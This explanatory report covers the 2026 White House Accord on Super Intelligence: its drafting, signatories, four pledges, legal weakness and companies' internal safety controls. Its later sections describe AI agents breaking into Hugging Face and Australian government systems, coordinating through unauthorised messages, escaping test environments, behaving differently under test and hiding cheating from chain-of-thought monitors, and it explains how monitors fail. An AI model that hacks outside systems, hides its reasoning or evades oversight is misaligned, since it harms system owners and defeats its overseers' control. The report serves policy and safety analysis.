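# The White House Accord on Super Intelligence: the AI industry's voluntary safety pact with President Trump

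## How the accord came about and who signed it

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a voluntary agreement on the safety of the most capable AI models. President Donald Trump and executives of six American technology companies signed it on 29 September 2026. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarised the text as four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an outside auditor assess it independently, and put a board committee in charge of oversight. The agreement created no new regulatory requirements.

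A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability yet reached. The term includes the models behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can write, program, reason about science and, when set up as "agents", carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A chess program that can do nothing else is not a frontier model, even if it plays better than anyone alive. A developer first trains a frontier model, a computation that can occupy a data centre for months, and then deploys it, which means putting it to use for customers or inside the company. As models improve, the term covers different ones from one year to the next.

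The accord's first pledge covers both capabilities and alignment. Capability is what a model can do, and alignment is the degree to which it pursues what its developers and users intend. A model can be very capable but poorly aligned, like an agent that is told to pass a security test and breaks into another company's server to get the answers. Developers and users can also want different things, as when a user asks for help with a weapon and the developer wants the model to refuse.

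A law applies to everyone within its scope, whether or not they agreed to it, and an authority can investigate and punish breaches. A voluntary commitment applies only to those who make it. They choose the wording, can usually withdraw, and mostly risk embarrassment if they break it. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It binds the agencies but rarely puts duties on private companies by itself, and a later president can revoke it. Trump signed two relevant orders, one in June 2026 and one on the day of the accord.

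### The months before

Trump's order of 2 June set up an AI working group. Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology. In the institute's *FLI President on the White House Executive Order* (2026), he welcomed the order because it directed the federal government to start addressing frontier AI as a threat to national security and the economy. But he thought voluntary frameworks were not enough. A single system such as Anthropic's Mythos could already find software vulnerabilities that experts had missed for decades, and Aguirre wanted a mandatory government review before release, with the power to block a model.

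Over the summer, several companies disclosed that their models had entered computer systems without permission. *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models hacked the Australian government and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open-source AI. Anthropic found four cases of its own, and Meta reported that a model had reached beyond its environment during testing. Before these disclosures, the public argument about losing control of AI had been largely about the future.

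The White House was meanwhile weighing a national AI regulator. Industry would have run both versions under consideration, according to Constantin (2026), *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*. One was modelled on FINRA, the private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under a federal agency's supervision. The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026) relays a Business Insider story, based on one senior White House official's account, that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, raised objections when Trump phoned him in the week of 17 August. Zuckerberg argued that anyone Trump appointed to the body should share the president's light-touch approach, but he did not ask Trump to scrap the plan.

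In September, people inside the AI industry called for slower development. A researcher resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a global slowdown in AI development, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and other AI executives agreed with him. Amodei had also proposed a regulator that could block a model's release. On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, and the next day Altman told CNBC that pacing progress sometimes meant not training a model at all.

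The same companies were also raising large sums of money. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Anthropic's leaked prospectus for a stock market listing described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and included a warning to investors that AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity. OpenAI had postponed its own listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", and was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. A company raising money on this scale has an obvious reason to prefer promises that its rivals also make, because it would fall behind if it slowed down alone. But none of the accord's four layers deals with the pace of AI development.

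In a nationwide Reuters/Ipsos poll taken from 17 to 20 September, about 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). The first figure is more awkward for a policy of self-regulation because it measures doubt about the companies that would be regulating themselves. The poll closed nine days before the signing, so it does not measure the public's reaction to the accord.

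Data centres, the large buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, had also become a grievance. People living near proposed sites objected to the demand for electricity, the effect on utility bills and other local consequences. The opposition came from voters in both parties, and it complicated the midterm elections, due on 3 November, for Republican candidates because the president wanted more data centres as fast as possible.

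Congress had passed no law on the safety of frontier models, but California had. Its law requires AI companies to publish a safety framework and a plan for mitigating catastrophic risks, and to report any loss of control of a model. OpenAI backed the law in August and asked the state to add monitoring of models during their development. In September, the federal options were to wait for Congress, create some kind of regulator, or ask the companies to make promises.

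### A draft from Meta

The promises originated with Meta, one of the companies that made them. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced the idea to the state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the week before the signing. The rest of this account comes from Stan (2026), *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, which drew on Gold's story and a later one in Politico. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, and talked with him. Zuckerberg then spoke to Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, about principles that the executives could take to their next meeting with Trump. He circulated a draft before that meeting, and Huang helped gather support for it among the guests.

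This account rests entirely on anonymous sources. Gold had one source and two more who confirmed the account. Politico's reporters cited five people familiar with the meeting, who described Zuckerberg as the chief architect. Two of the five added that Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text. Meta declined to comment to Politico. Zuckerberg probably drafted the accord, though probably with help.

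The accord's origin helps explain why it attempts so little. It is under 400 words long, and New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) counts just four substantive points in it. The accord's author had argued a month earlier that any regulator should have a light touch, and he had about a week to produce a text that Amodei, who wanted much more, would also sign. Zuckerberg himself told reporters that this was not the only thing the companies would ever do. He called it a start and an accord "that the whole industry could come to".

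### The events of 29 September

Trump spent the morning launching America.gov, a website with an AI chatbot that helps people navigate government services. At the launch, he promised never to stifle the growth of AI and rejected calls for "guardrails", the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The event's programme listed Google, Meta and SpaceX, which all signed the accord that day, among the sponsors.

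A closed-door lunch followed in the East Room of the White House. Johnson attended, along with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and many technology executives. The seating chart that Trump posted online put Huang on his right and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, on his left. Afterward, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*, Trump came out to the driveway with Johnson and the chief executives and took questions for about half an hour while they stood in a row behind him.

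Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", and said he was seeing "tremendous self-policing". He pulled Zuckerberg forward to explain the contents. He also mentioned a board of about ten people to watch over the enterprise and an official to oversee the agreement. Vice President JD Vance explained that day that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Late that evening, Trump posted the accord on Truth Social, his social media site, as one page of text with a second page for the signatures. Five days later, he announced a federal task force.

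The accord takes its name from an executive order that Trump signed the same day, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the order's purpose as replacing the term "artificial intelligence". Federal agencies are to use "super intelligence" instead, and Trump called on Congress to write the new term into law. The term could confuse readers because researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that far surpasses human beings at nearly everything, and some of them regard building one as the greatest danger in the field. The order uses "super intelligence" for all AI, including basic chatbots. The accord's pledges concern frontier models of the kind that companies train and sell now, not the hypothetical AI that researchers had in mind.

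Trump also told reporters that the executives had agreed to calm local opposition to data centres by giving more financial support to schools or by taking steps to reduce energy costs. He said they would make "massive contributions to communities" and that data centres would be "very popular". If the opposition continued, he suggested, the companies would have to build overseas. None of the accord's four steps concerns data centres. Neither Rugaber and colleagues nor The Straits Times reported a sum, a date or a named community, so a town would have very little basis for holding a company to these promises.

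The people in the driveway did not all describe the agreement the same way. Amodei said that the technology had "very real risks" and that the mechanism for dealing with them was still under discussion; he saw the accord as only a start. David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, wrote on X that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety thanks to the president's leadership. Basu took this to mean that Sacks considered the job done. Trump was inclined to move quickly. The United States and China had agreed during Xi's visit on a channel for handling AI incidents, but Trump said he had not wanted to do anything with China, because America was ahead.

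### Who signed, and who did not

Besides Trump, six people put their names to the accord. The list comes from Rugaber and colleagues.

| Signer | Position | Company | Part in frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive | Anthropic | Develops the Claude models |
| Sundar Pichai | Chief executive | Google | Develops the Gemini models |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Chief executive | Meta | Develops its own models |
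| Greg Brockman | President | OpenAI | Develops the GPT models and ChatGPT |
| Jensen Huang | Chief executive | Nvidia | Designs the chips on which many developers train their models |
| Elon Musk | Founder of xAI | SpaceX, which now includes xAI | Develops the Grok models |

Brockman signed for OpenAI, although Altman's name appears in the headlines of many stories about the accord. Altman gave the keynote speech that day at OpenAI's developer conference in Silicon Valley, which may fully explain his absence. Midway through the speech, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political action committee aligned with Trump. Altman is linked to the accord mainly by timing. In an interview reported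 the following week, he argued that the world should accept some harms from AI for the sake of its benefits.

Nvidia differs from the other signatories. The accord addresses companies that train and deploy frontier models. Nvidia releases models too, but it earns its money from the chips that other developers buy. Its signature reflects Huang's part in assembling the agreement, but it brings far fewer frontier models under the pledges than another large developer's signature would have.

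At least two candidates for that signature were at the lunch. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, both attended, but neither company signed, Stan reports. Both companies build their own AI models, rent out computing power on a vast scale, and have invested heavily in signatories, Microsoft in OpenAI and Amazon in Anthropic. Lisa Su, who runs the chip maker AMD, also attended and is not among the signers, though her company, like Nvidia, is chiefly a supplier.

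It is unclear why Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Rugaber and colleagues, Basu and Mascellino all list the signatories without mentioning the two absences. The lack of a signature does not show that either company refused, since Zuckerberg circulated the draft only shortly before the lunch and a company may want its lawyers to review even a one-page pledge. OpenAI and Anthropic did sign, but their signatures do not commit their investors, including Microsoft and Amazon, to the pledges.

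Fortune's 5 October headline, "The industry signs on", is therefore too broad. The signatories were five of the best-known American developers of frontier models and their most important chip supplier. They include the three companies whose disclosures of hacking did so much to bring about the meeting. Two of the country's largest technology companies did not sign, nor did any foreign developer, including DeepSeek and Alibaba in China and Mistral in France. The Fortune article, by Quiroz-Gutierrez, names no additional signatories and refers only to the White House signing of the week before. It is uncertain whether any company has joined since then.

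## What the accord says and whether it binds anyone

News reports use two names for the same agreement. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that Trump published it as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* and Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* call the signed document the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The first is probably the name of the whole document and the second the name of the joint statement inside it, and the choice of name has no legal effect.

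The statement opens with the belief that each company must answer for the safety of "its own technology" and should earn the trust of customers and the public. Companies that train and deploy frontier models are to have robust processes for resolving problems promptly, and the four pledges describe those processes. Because each signatory answers only for its own models, none has a duty to check a rival's. A bank that builds a service on Claude, for example, has made no commitment under the accord.

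Press accounts differ over how strong the accord's language is. Free Press Journal describes the accord as requiring and mandating measures, but neither verb appears in the passages it quotes. Mascellino writes that companies "should" establish the four layers.

### The four pledges

In the pledge on internal controls, signatories promise to monitor what their models can do and how well aligned they are during training and deployment. The areas named for monitoring are cybersecurity, biosecurity (here, the risk that a model helps someone make or release a dangerous pathogen) and chemical threats. The controls are also meant to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

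The monitoring part of the pledge is weaker than the part about hacking. It only requires a company to look for dangers, so a company that finds its model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent has kept that part of the pledge. The part about hacking is a promise about results, so a single break-in could show that a company had failed to keep it. It also applies at all times, which matters because the summer's incidents happened during testing, arguably neither training nor deployment. Mascellino notes that Anthropic's models had reached the internet from evaluation environments.

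The word "unintended" is imprecise, though. If a user tells an agent to break into a hospital's records, the user intends the access but the developer does not. If a developer deliberately sends an agent into a website whose owner has forbidden automated visits, the access is unauthorised but intended, so the pledge does not seem to cover it. The pledge also does not define "robust" or "frontier model". Its list of dangers is open-ended ("areas like"), so a company may choose whether to monitor others, such as nuclear weapons, mass persuasion or the automation of AI research.

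A signatory must also "empower an internal team" to make sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that any problems get fixed. The pledge does not specify the team's powers, including whether it can hold up a project while it investigates. It also leaves open whom the team reports to and whether its members may build the models they check.

The most problematic phrase in the accord is "as intended", because each company decides what its controls are intended to do. Suppose a company sets its monitoring software to read one in every thousand conversations, and the software does so. The controls are operating as intended, so the team has no fault to report, even if the sample is far too small to catch anything.

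The audit pledge repeats the phrase. A signatory is to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who will assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection are operating as intended. An outsider could do this well without judging whether the controls are adequate or the model is safe. Auditors usually test a company's procedures and evaluators usually test the model itself, so the word "or" lets a company choose either kind of expert. The pledge does not define independence or specify how much the outsider may see or how often the assessment has to happen. "Partner with" suggests that the company chooses its own assessor, and presumably it can also replace them.

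Finally, a signatory is to designate an independent committee of its board of directors to oversee the people who run the controls, receive reports from them and from the internal and external auditors, and ensure that the company fixes the problems they find. The accord does not require anyone to send these reports beyond the committee. It again does not define "independent". Stock exchanges have independence tests for directors of listed companies, but OpenAI is not listed. Those tests are meant to keep people with financial ties to the company off important committees, and they don't check whether directors can understand a report on an AI model.

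The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices for AI safety. This is the accord's only collective promise, and the meetings could define many of the words the accord leaves undefined. If they set a standard for "robust", the companies would be deciding for themselves how much the pledge on internal controls requires.

### What the text leaves out

Several things that a reader might expect in a safety agreement are missing from the four pledges.

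- No level of capability or risk triggers any particular action. Each company decides what counts as a problem and when it has fixed one.
- The pledges had no dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies and the federal task force agreed on some in December, though even these do not fix when the auditors must finish their work.
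- No company has to publish anything, send a report to the government, or warn the owner of a system that its model has entered.
- There is no penalty for breaking a pledge, and nobody outside the companies has the job of deciding whether one of them has done so.
- Nobody gains the power to stop a release or a training run.
- None of the pledges has a fixed term or a procedure for leaving.

Some of these gaps are easier to close than others. Setting dates took a little over two months. A commitment to publish would be simple to add, though companies would object to revealing weaknesses that an attacker could use. The lack of a power to stop a release is more serious because the accord's remedy for every problem is to fix it, and a fix may not exist. If a model keeps finding ways out of its test environment and nobody knows why, the company needs to decide whether to keep training it. Its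 board of directors can already order a halt under ordinary company law, but the accord does not identify any finding that should lead the board to do so.

### "Morally binding"

Trump called the accord "morally binding," a phrase with no technical legal meaning. The signatories ought to keep their word, but nobody can make them. Kanchwala writes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that the pact does not create legally binding rules. Trump's signature does not change that, because imposing duties on private companies generally requires an act of Congress or a regulation that an agency issues under one.

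Moral obligations have some force. Six executives signed the accord in public, their employees can read it, and people at these companies have already resigned in protest and leaked internal emails to newspapers. A president can also show displeasure through public attacks or decisions about government contracts. But outside pressure depends on people finding out that a company has broken its commitments, and under the accord the evidence stays inside the company.

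Trump's other remarks that day suggest that he was thinking of a different problem, people misusing the models. He told reporters that he expected people to use frontier models for good, and that the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA would "nab" those who did not. These agencies could pursue criminals or foreign spies who misuse a model, although the CIA has no police powers inside the United States. Duball points out that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal agency most concerned with whether companies keep their promises to the public. Trump also said that the models were so complex that it was very hard for someone to "get into" them, which seems at odds with the promise six companies made that day to let outsiders assess their controls.

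According to Mascellino, the accord states that it may eventually make sense to write the measures into laws or regulations, but that the signatories commit to them regardless. The companies therefore cannot excuse delay by saying that they are waiting for Congress. The statement does not oblige any of them to support a bill, and the phrase "may eventually" is loose enough that they could still oppose one.

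Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* went further and reported that the White House was weighing whether to turn the framework into binding regulation, which was probably too generous a reading. Duball describes the pact as a stopgap for federal legislation that Trump continued to oppose. House Speaker Johnson told reporters that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the proposals in an earlier House report on AI, and called consensus "elusive". If Congress enacted the four pledges word for word, it would create a legal duty to have controls that work as their owner intended.

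### Deceptive business practices

A voluntary promise can have legal consequences through laws that predate frontier models. These laws cover what companies tell their customers and investors, and the damage the companies cause.

The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers. It must show that a company's statement, omission or practice was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, and that it was material, meaning likely to affect their choices. It does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive or that anyone lost money. Only the commission can enforce this federal law, so customers cannot sue under it.

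Broken promises have led to such cases before. The FTC accused Facebook, now Meta, of telling users that they could keep information private and then sharing it. The company settled, and the FTC's order took effect in 2012. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. A first deception case usually ends in an order, and the large penalties come when a company violates it.

The FTC would find it harder to make a case over the accord than over a privacy setting that doesn't work, because lawyers could argue for years over whether a control was "robust". The accord's stated aim of building trust with customers helps the FTC, since a company could not easily claim that it had been addressing only the president. But the FTC would also have to persuade a court that the accord was likely to influence people's choice of chatbot. It would have a better case if a company falsely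 advertised that an independent auditor had checked its controls, because that claim is specific and either true or false. For the same reason, a company's later claims to have kept its pledges carry more legal risk than the pledges themselves.

It is unclear whether the FTC would bring a case. Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made the commission's chairman in 2025, is a vice chair of the task force that agreed on the December deadlines with the companies.

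State attorneys general can enforce their states' laws against deceptive practices without the president's approval. California's law also lets private parties sue, but only if they lost money or property because of the practice. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the state's supreme court held that Nike's public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories were commercial speech, so the state's false advertising laws could apply to them. Nike had made the statements to defend its reputation, in press releases and letters rather than ordinary advertisements. A court could treat a company's statements about AI safety the same way.

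California could also enforce the accord's pledges more directly if a signatory copied them into its published safety framework. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that breaks its own framework or makes materially misleading statements about it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) examines the law's first year.

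### Statements to investors

Securities law covers what companies tell investors. An investor who sues for fraud under Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule, must prove that the company made a false or misleading statement about something material, and did so knowingly or with extreme recklessness. The investor must also prove that they relied on the statement in buying or selling, and lost money because it was untrue. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator, can bring its own case without proving reliance or loss.

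Most claims based on the accord alone would probably fail at the first step. To show that a promise was false, the investor would need evidence that the company never meant to keep it, and breaking it later is not enough. Courts are also reluctant to treat general statements of good conduct as facts. Hewlett-Packard's shareholders sued after its chief executive, Mark Hurd, left over breaches of the code of ethics that the company had publicly promoted. A federal appeals court ruled against them in 2017 because it considered the code a statement of aspirations, not a claim that everyone was obeying it. A judge could easily read "robust internal controls" the same way.

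Here too, a factual claim is riskier. Suppose a listed company announced that its board committee had reviewed the auditor's report and found no serious problems, when the report described a model that had escaped its test environment twice. If the share price fell when the truth came out, investors would have the beginnings of an ordinary fraud case.

### Private suits

A claimant who tried to enforce the accord as a contract would probably fail. A contract needs reasonably definite terms and an exchange, in which each side gives or promises something in return. The four pledges describe what the companies will do, but not anything the government will give them in return. Members of the public are not parties, and would have to show that the signatories meant to give them enforceable rights. American courts sometimes enforce a promise without an exchange if someone reasonably relied on it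 and suffered as a result, but they generally expect the promise to be clear. The part about hacking might be clear enough, but the claimant would still have to explain what they did differently because of it.

A negligence claim is more promising. The claimant must show that the company owed them a duty of care, did less than a reasonable company would have done, and harmed them as a result. Many courts reject negligence claims when the only harm is financial, which could exclude some victims of a computer breach. The accord would not settle any of these points, but it could serve as evidence of what is reasonable. A developer that used no outside auditor would have trouble arguing that audits were impractical after six companies, including its closest competitors, had agreed to them. The argument could also work against Microsoft or Amazon, though neither signed.

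Keeping the pledges would not guarantee a company protection from liability either. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs lacked working radios, which would have picked up weather warnings. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time, but the court reasoned that a whole industry can fall short of reasonable care. A modern court could reach the same conclusion about standards that AI companies write for themselves.

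Shareholders can also sue directors on the company's behalf for failing to supervise it. This is difficult under the law of Delaware, which governs many large American companies, because shareholders must show that the directors made no good-faith effort to set up a system of oversight, or that they set one up and consciously ignored the information it produced. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the state's supreme court allowed such a suit against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a deadly outbreak of listeria. The board had no committee responsible for food safety. Designating the committee described in the accord would help directors answer the charge that they had no oversight system, but it would also leave them more exposed if they received an alarming report and did nothing.

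The accord's largest legal effect may come through those reports. If a company keeps its pledges, its internal team, its auditor and its board committee will all produce documents about what is wrong with its models. In a lawsuit, each side can usually demand relevant documents from the other. A report that warned of a danger six months before an accident would help prove that the company could have foreseen it. Some companies will have lawyers commission the most sensitive reviews to keep them confidential, and others may prefer auditors who put less in writing.

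### Liability without the accord

Anthropic was already warning investors about lawsuits when Amodei signed. According to Duball, who cites a Reuters report on the company's prospectus, Anthropic expected it could face "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its chatbots, partly because it is unclear which laws apply to the harm they cause. The company also wrote that its models' ability to act autonomously could increase the potential for harm, since errors, misalignment or security exploits "may result in real-world consequences".

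Warnings like these are partly a legal defence, because an investor who has read about a risk cannot easily complain later that the company hid it. Companies have an especially strong incentive to be frank in a share offering, because people who buy shares under a registration statement, the legal filing that contains the prospectus, can sue over a material falsehood in it without proving intent to deceive. A company can still mislead investors by describing something as a mere possibility after it has happened, as a federal appeals court said in 2021 in a case against Alphabet, Google's parent company, over a software flaw that had exposed users' data. Anthropic has already disclosed four cases of unauthorised access by its models, so it would be unwise to present such access as hypothetical.

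OpenAI's exposure is more immediate because it faces a class action over its models' breach of Hugging Face. In a class action, a few claimants sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the law firm Gerstein Harrow filed the case in the San Francisco Superior Court, according to Duball's summary of Wired's account. They allege that the breach violated California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, an anti-hacking law that lets owners of computer systems or data sue for compensation if they suffer damage or loss.

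Much may depend on the word "knowingly". Most offences in the anti-hacking law involve someone who knowingly gains access without permission, and legislators wrote it with human intruders in mind. OpenAI could argue that nobody at the company knew what the model was doing. The claimants cite California's frontier AI law to argue that the model's autonomy is not a sufficient defence. A separate California statute, in force since January 2026, bars a company that developed or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. But the claimants must still prove everything else, including knowledge where the law requires it.

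The accord played no part in this lawsuit because the breach happened before the signing. After a similar breach today, claimants could also cite OpenAI's promise of controls to ensure that its models would not hack. In a negligence claim, that promise would make it hard for OpenAI to call the danger unforeseeable, though it would not prove that anyone at the company knew of the intrusion.

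## Internal controls and the teams that run them

The accord's first two pledges describe work that large AI developers already do in some form. Staff test a model for dangerous abilities, monitor its behavior, report problems to someone with authority, fix them and check the fixes. The pledge on internal controls covers the testing and monitoring. Under the other pledge, an internal team is supposed to make sure that the controls work and that problems get fixed. OpenAI and Anthropic both published detailed accounts of how their controls failed in 2026, so the pledges can be compared with real cases.

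### From test to correction

A capability test sets a model tasks that a dangerous model could do and counts how many it completes. ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test, has 898 tasks, each of which requires the model to turn a real flaw in popular software into a working attack. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, quotes the results that the test's designers published in May. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed 157 tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 120, GPT-5.4 completed 54, and the other models completed fewer than 15 each.

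Biology is harder to test because nobody can ask a model to help make a real pathogen and see whether it works. Developers use substitutes, such as questions that only an experienced laboratory scientist could answer, or trials that compare novices using the model with novices using only the internet. These tests measure parts of the task, so someone still has to judge how much the model would help with the whole task.

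A high score is good evidence that a model can do something, but a low score is much weaker evidence that it can't. The testers may not have given the model enough time or the right tools, and some models detect tests and behave differently in them. Testers also switch off many of the public version's safeguards to measure a model's full ability, so a cybersecurity test can be one of the most dangerous things a developer does with a model.

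Capability tests do not show what a model tends to do when nobody has asked it for anything harmful. To find out, developers keep transcripts of what the model writes and does. These often include the chain of thought, the working notes that a model writes before it acts. The notes can be frank. In July, one of OpenAI's agents described its own attack on another company as "arguably unauthorized". A second model usually reads the transcripts and flags anything suspicious, but it can only do this for runs it has been connected to.

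The volume of transcripts is also a problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts for signs that a model had reached the internet. The first pass flagged 9.2 million, about 2%, which was still far more than people could read, so Claude reviewed them. A model that reviews transcripts from its own model family may share that family's blind spots.

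Monitors also make mistakes. A very sensitive one raises so many false alarms that staff start to dismiss them, and a less sensitive one misses real problems. An alert at least records when the company could have known about a problem.

The alert then has to reach a person who understands it and can stop the work. The only evidence of this step may be a few emails and an entry in an incident log. Pressure to meet a release date can also do the most damage here, because the person with the power to stop a test is often the one who needs its results.

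A correction can mean closing a security hole, retraining the model, restricting access to it or withholding it. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September because it tended to deceive users on purpose, according to *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026). Retraining can hide a problem without fixing it. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that when they penalised a model for writing about cheating in its chain of thought, it often kept cheating but stopped mentioning it.

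To check a correction, staff repeat the conditions that led to the failure. After the summer's incidents, OpenAI built a test that measures how often a model attacks the computer systems around it while attempting ExploitGym. The rate fell more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. This result is reassuring for ChatGPT's users but less so for capability tests, where the developer deliberately leaves such protections off. A correction can also pass the check by blocking only the route the model took last time, leaving others open.

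### What the signatories already did

All six companies had published rules about dangerous capabilities before they signed the accord. In most of these safety frameworks, the company chooses capabilities to track, sets a threshold for each, and lists the safeguards it needs before it releases a model that crosses one. It usually publishes the test results in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model. The companies revise their frameworks often. The table describes versions from 2025, except for Anthropic's, which dates from early 2026.

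| Company and framework | Abilities that trigger action | Who decides on release | Can the safety team stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Help with chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by the model; automating AI research | The chief executive and a responsible scaling officer | Partly, because the officer must approve |
| Google, Frontier Safety Framework | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; automating AI research | Internal governance councils | Not alone; it makes its case to the councils |
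| Meta, Frontier AI Framework | Cyberattacks; help with chemical and biological weapons | Senior leadership | No; reviewers advise |
| Nvidia, Frontier AI Risk Assessment | Cyberattacks; help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; manipulation; large-scale discrimination | The head of the business unit, or a committee for the riskiest models | Only through that committee |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Help with biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Company leadership | No; an internal advisory group recommends |
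| SpaceX (xAI), Risk Management Framework | Help with biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control | Not specified | Not specified |

None of the six frameworks gives the safety team final authority. Anthropic comes closest, but its responsible scaling officer is closely tied to model development. Jared Kaplan, who took on the role in 2024, is also a co-founder and the company's chief science officer. At OpenAI, the final check on a release is the board of directors, which can reverse the leadership's decision. A company could keep the accord's second pledge without changing these arrangements.

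The frameworks already cover most of the dangers the accord names. The main exception is cybersecurity at Anthropic, which tests for it but had set no formal threshold. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of the model's hacking ability, although its policy did not require it to. The accord's requirement to monitor alignment adds more for Meta than for the others, because Meta's 2025 framework dealt with people misusing a model and said little about a model that pursues something its users never asked for.

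A more serious weakness is that most of these rules apply when a company is about to release a model. OpenAI's framework has a "critical" level that also requires safeguards during development. After the attack on Hugging Face, AI safety experts argued that OpenAI's models had reached that level for cybersecurity, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. OpenAI later wrote that its Astra models might have reached it. But a developer finds out whether a model has crossed a threshold by testing it, and by then the safeguards should already be in place.

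The first two pledges fit Nvidia badly. It can test its own models before release, but it publishes many of them for download and cannot monitor or correct copies that run on other people's computers. A pledge to monitor models "during deployment" means little for those copies. Google, Meta and OpenAI have the same problem with their downloadable models, although their best-known products run on computers they control. The pledges also leave out Nvidia's main business, selling chips. They do not commit it to check what customers train on those chips, which is probably where it has the most influence over AI safety.

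### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is OpenAI's account of the year's most serious incident. In May, agents in training runs began leaving messages for one another on an internal system, although OpenAI had not enabled communication between them. By 26 May, some had also reached the internet without permission. A team at OpenAI noticed both behaviours around that time, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not learn how significant this was.

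OpenAI had a second chance to stop the activity on 27 June, when a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it, according to OpenAI's August technical report. A week later, the agents' activity knocked the internal system offline. OpenAI took away the agents' access, closed the holes it knew about and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

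The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July while looking for answers to the test, and obtained some private data and passwords. ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026) puts the number of agents at about 700. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert about its own systems on 19 July, eight days after the break-in began and nearly eight weeks after the first sighting of agents on the internet. Staff connected the alert to Hugging Face a day later.

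OpenAI's investigation found that the agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages during the attack. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a rule about releases would not have applied to it.

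OpenAI also had a monitoring system that it had not connected to these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be a little optimistic, since OpenAI had already studied the incident and knew what to look for, but even a much shorter warning would have been useful.

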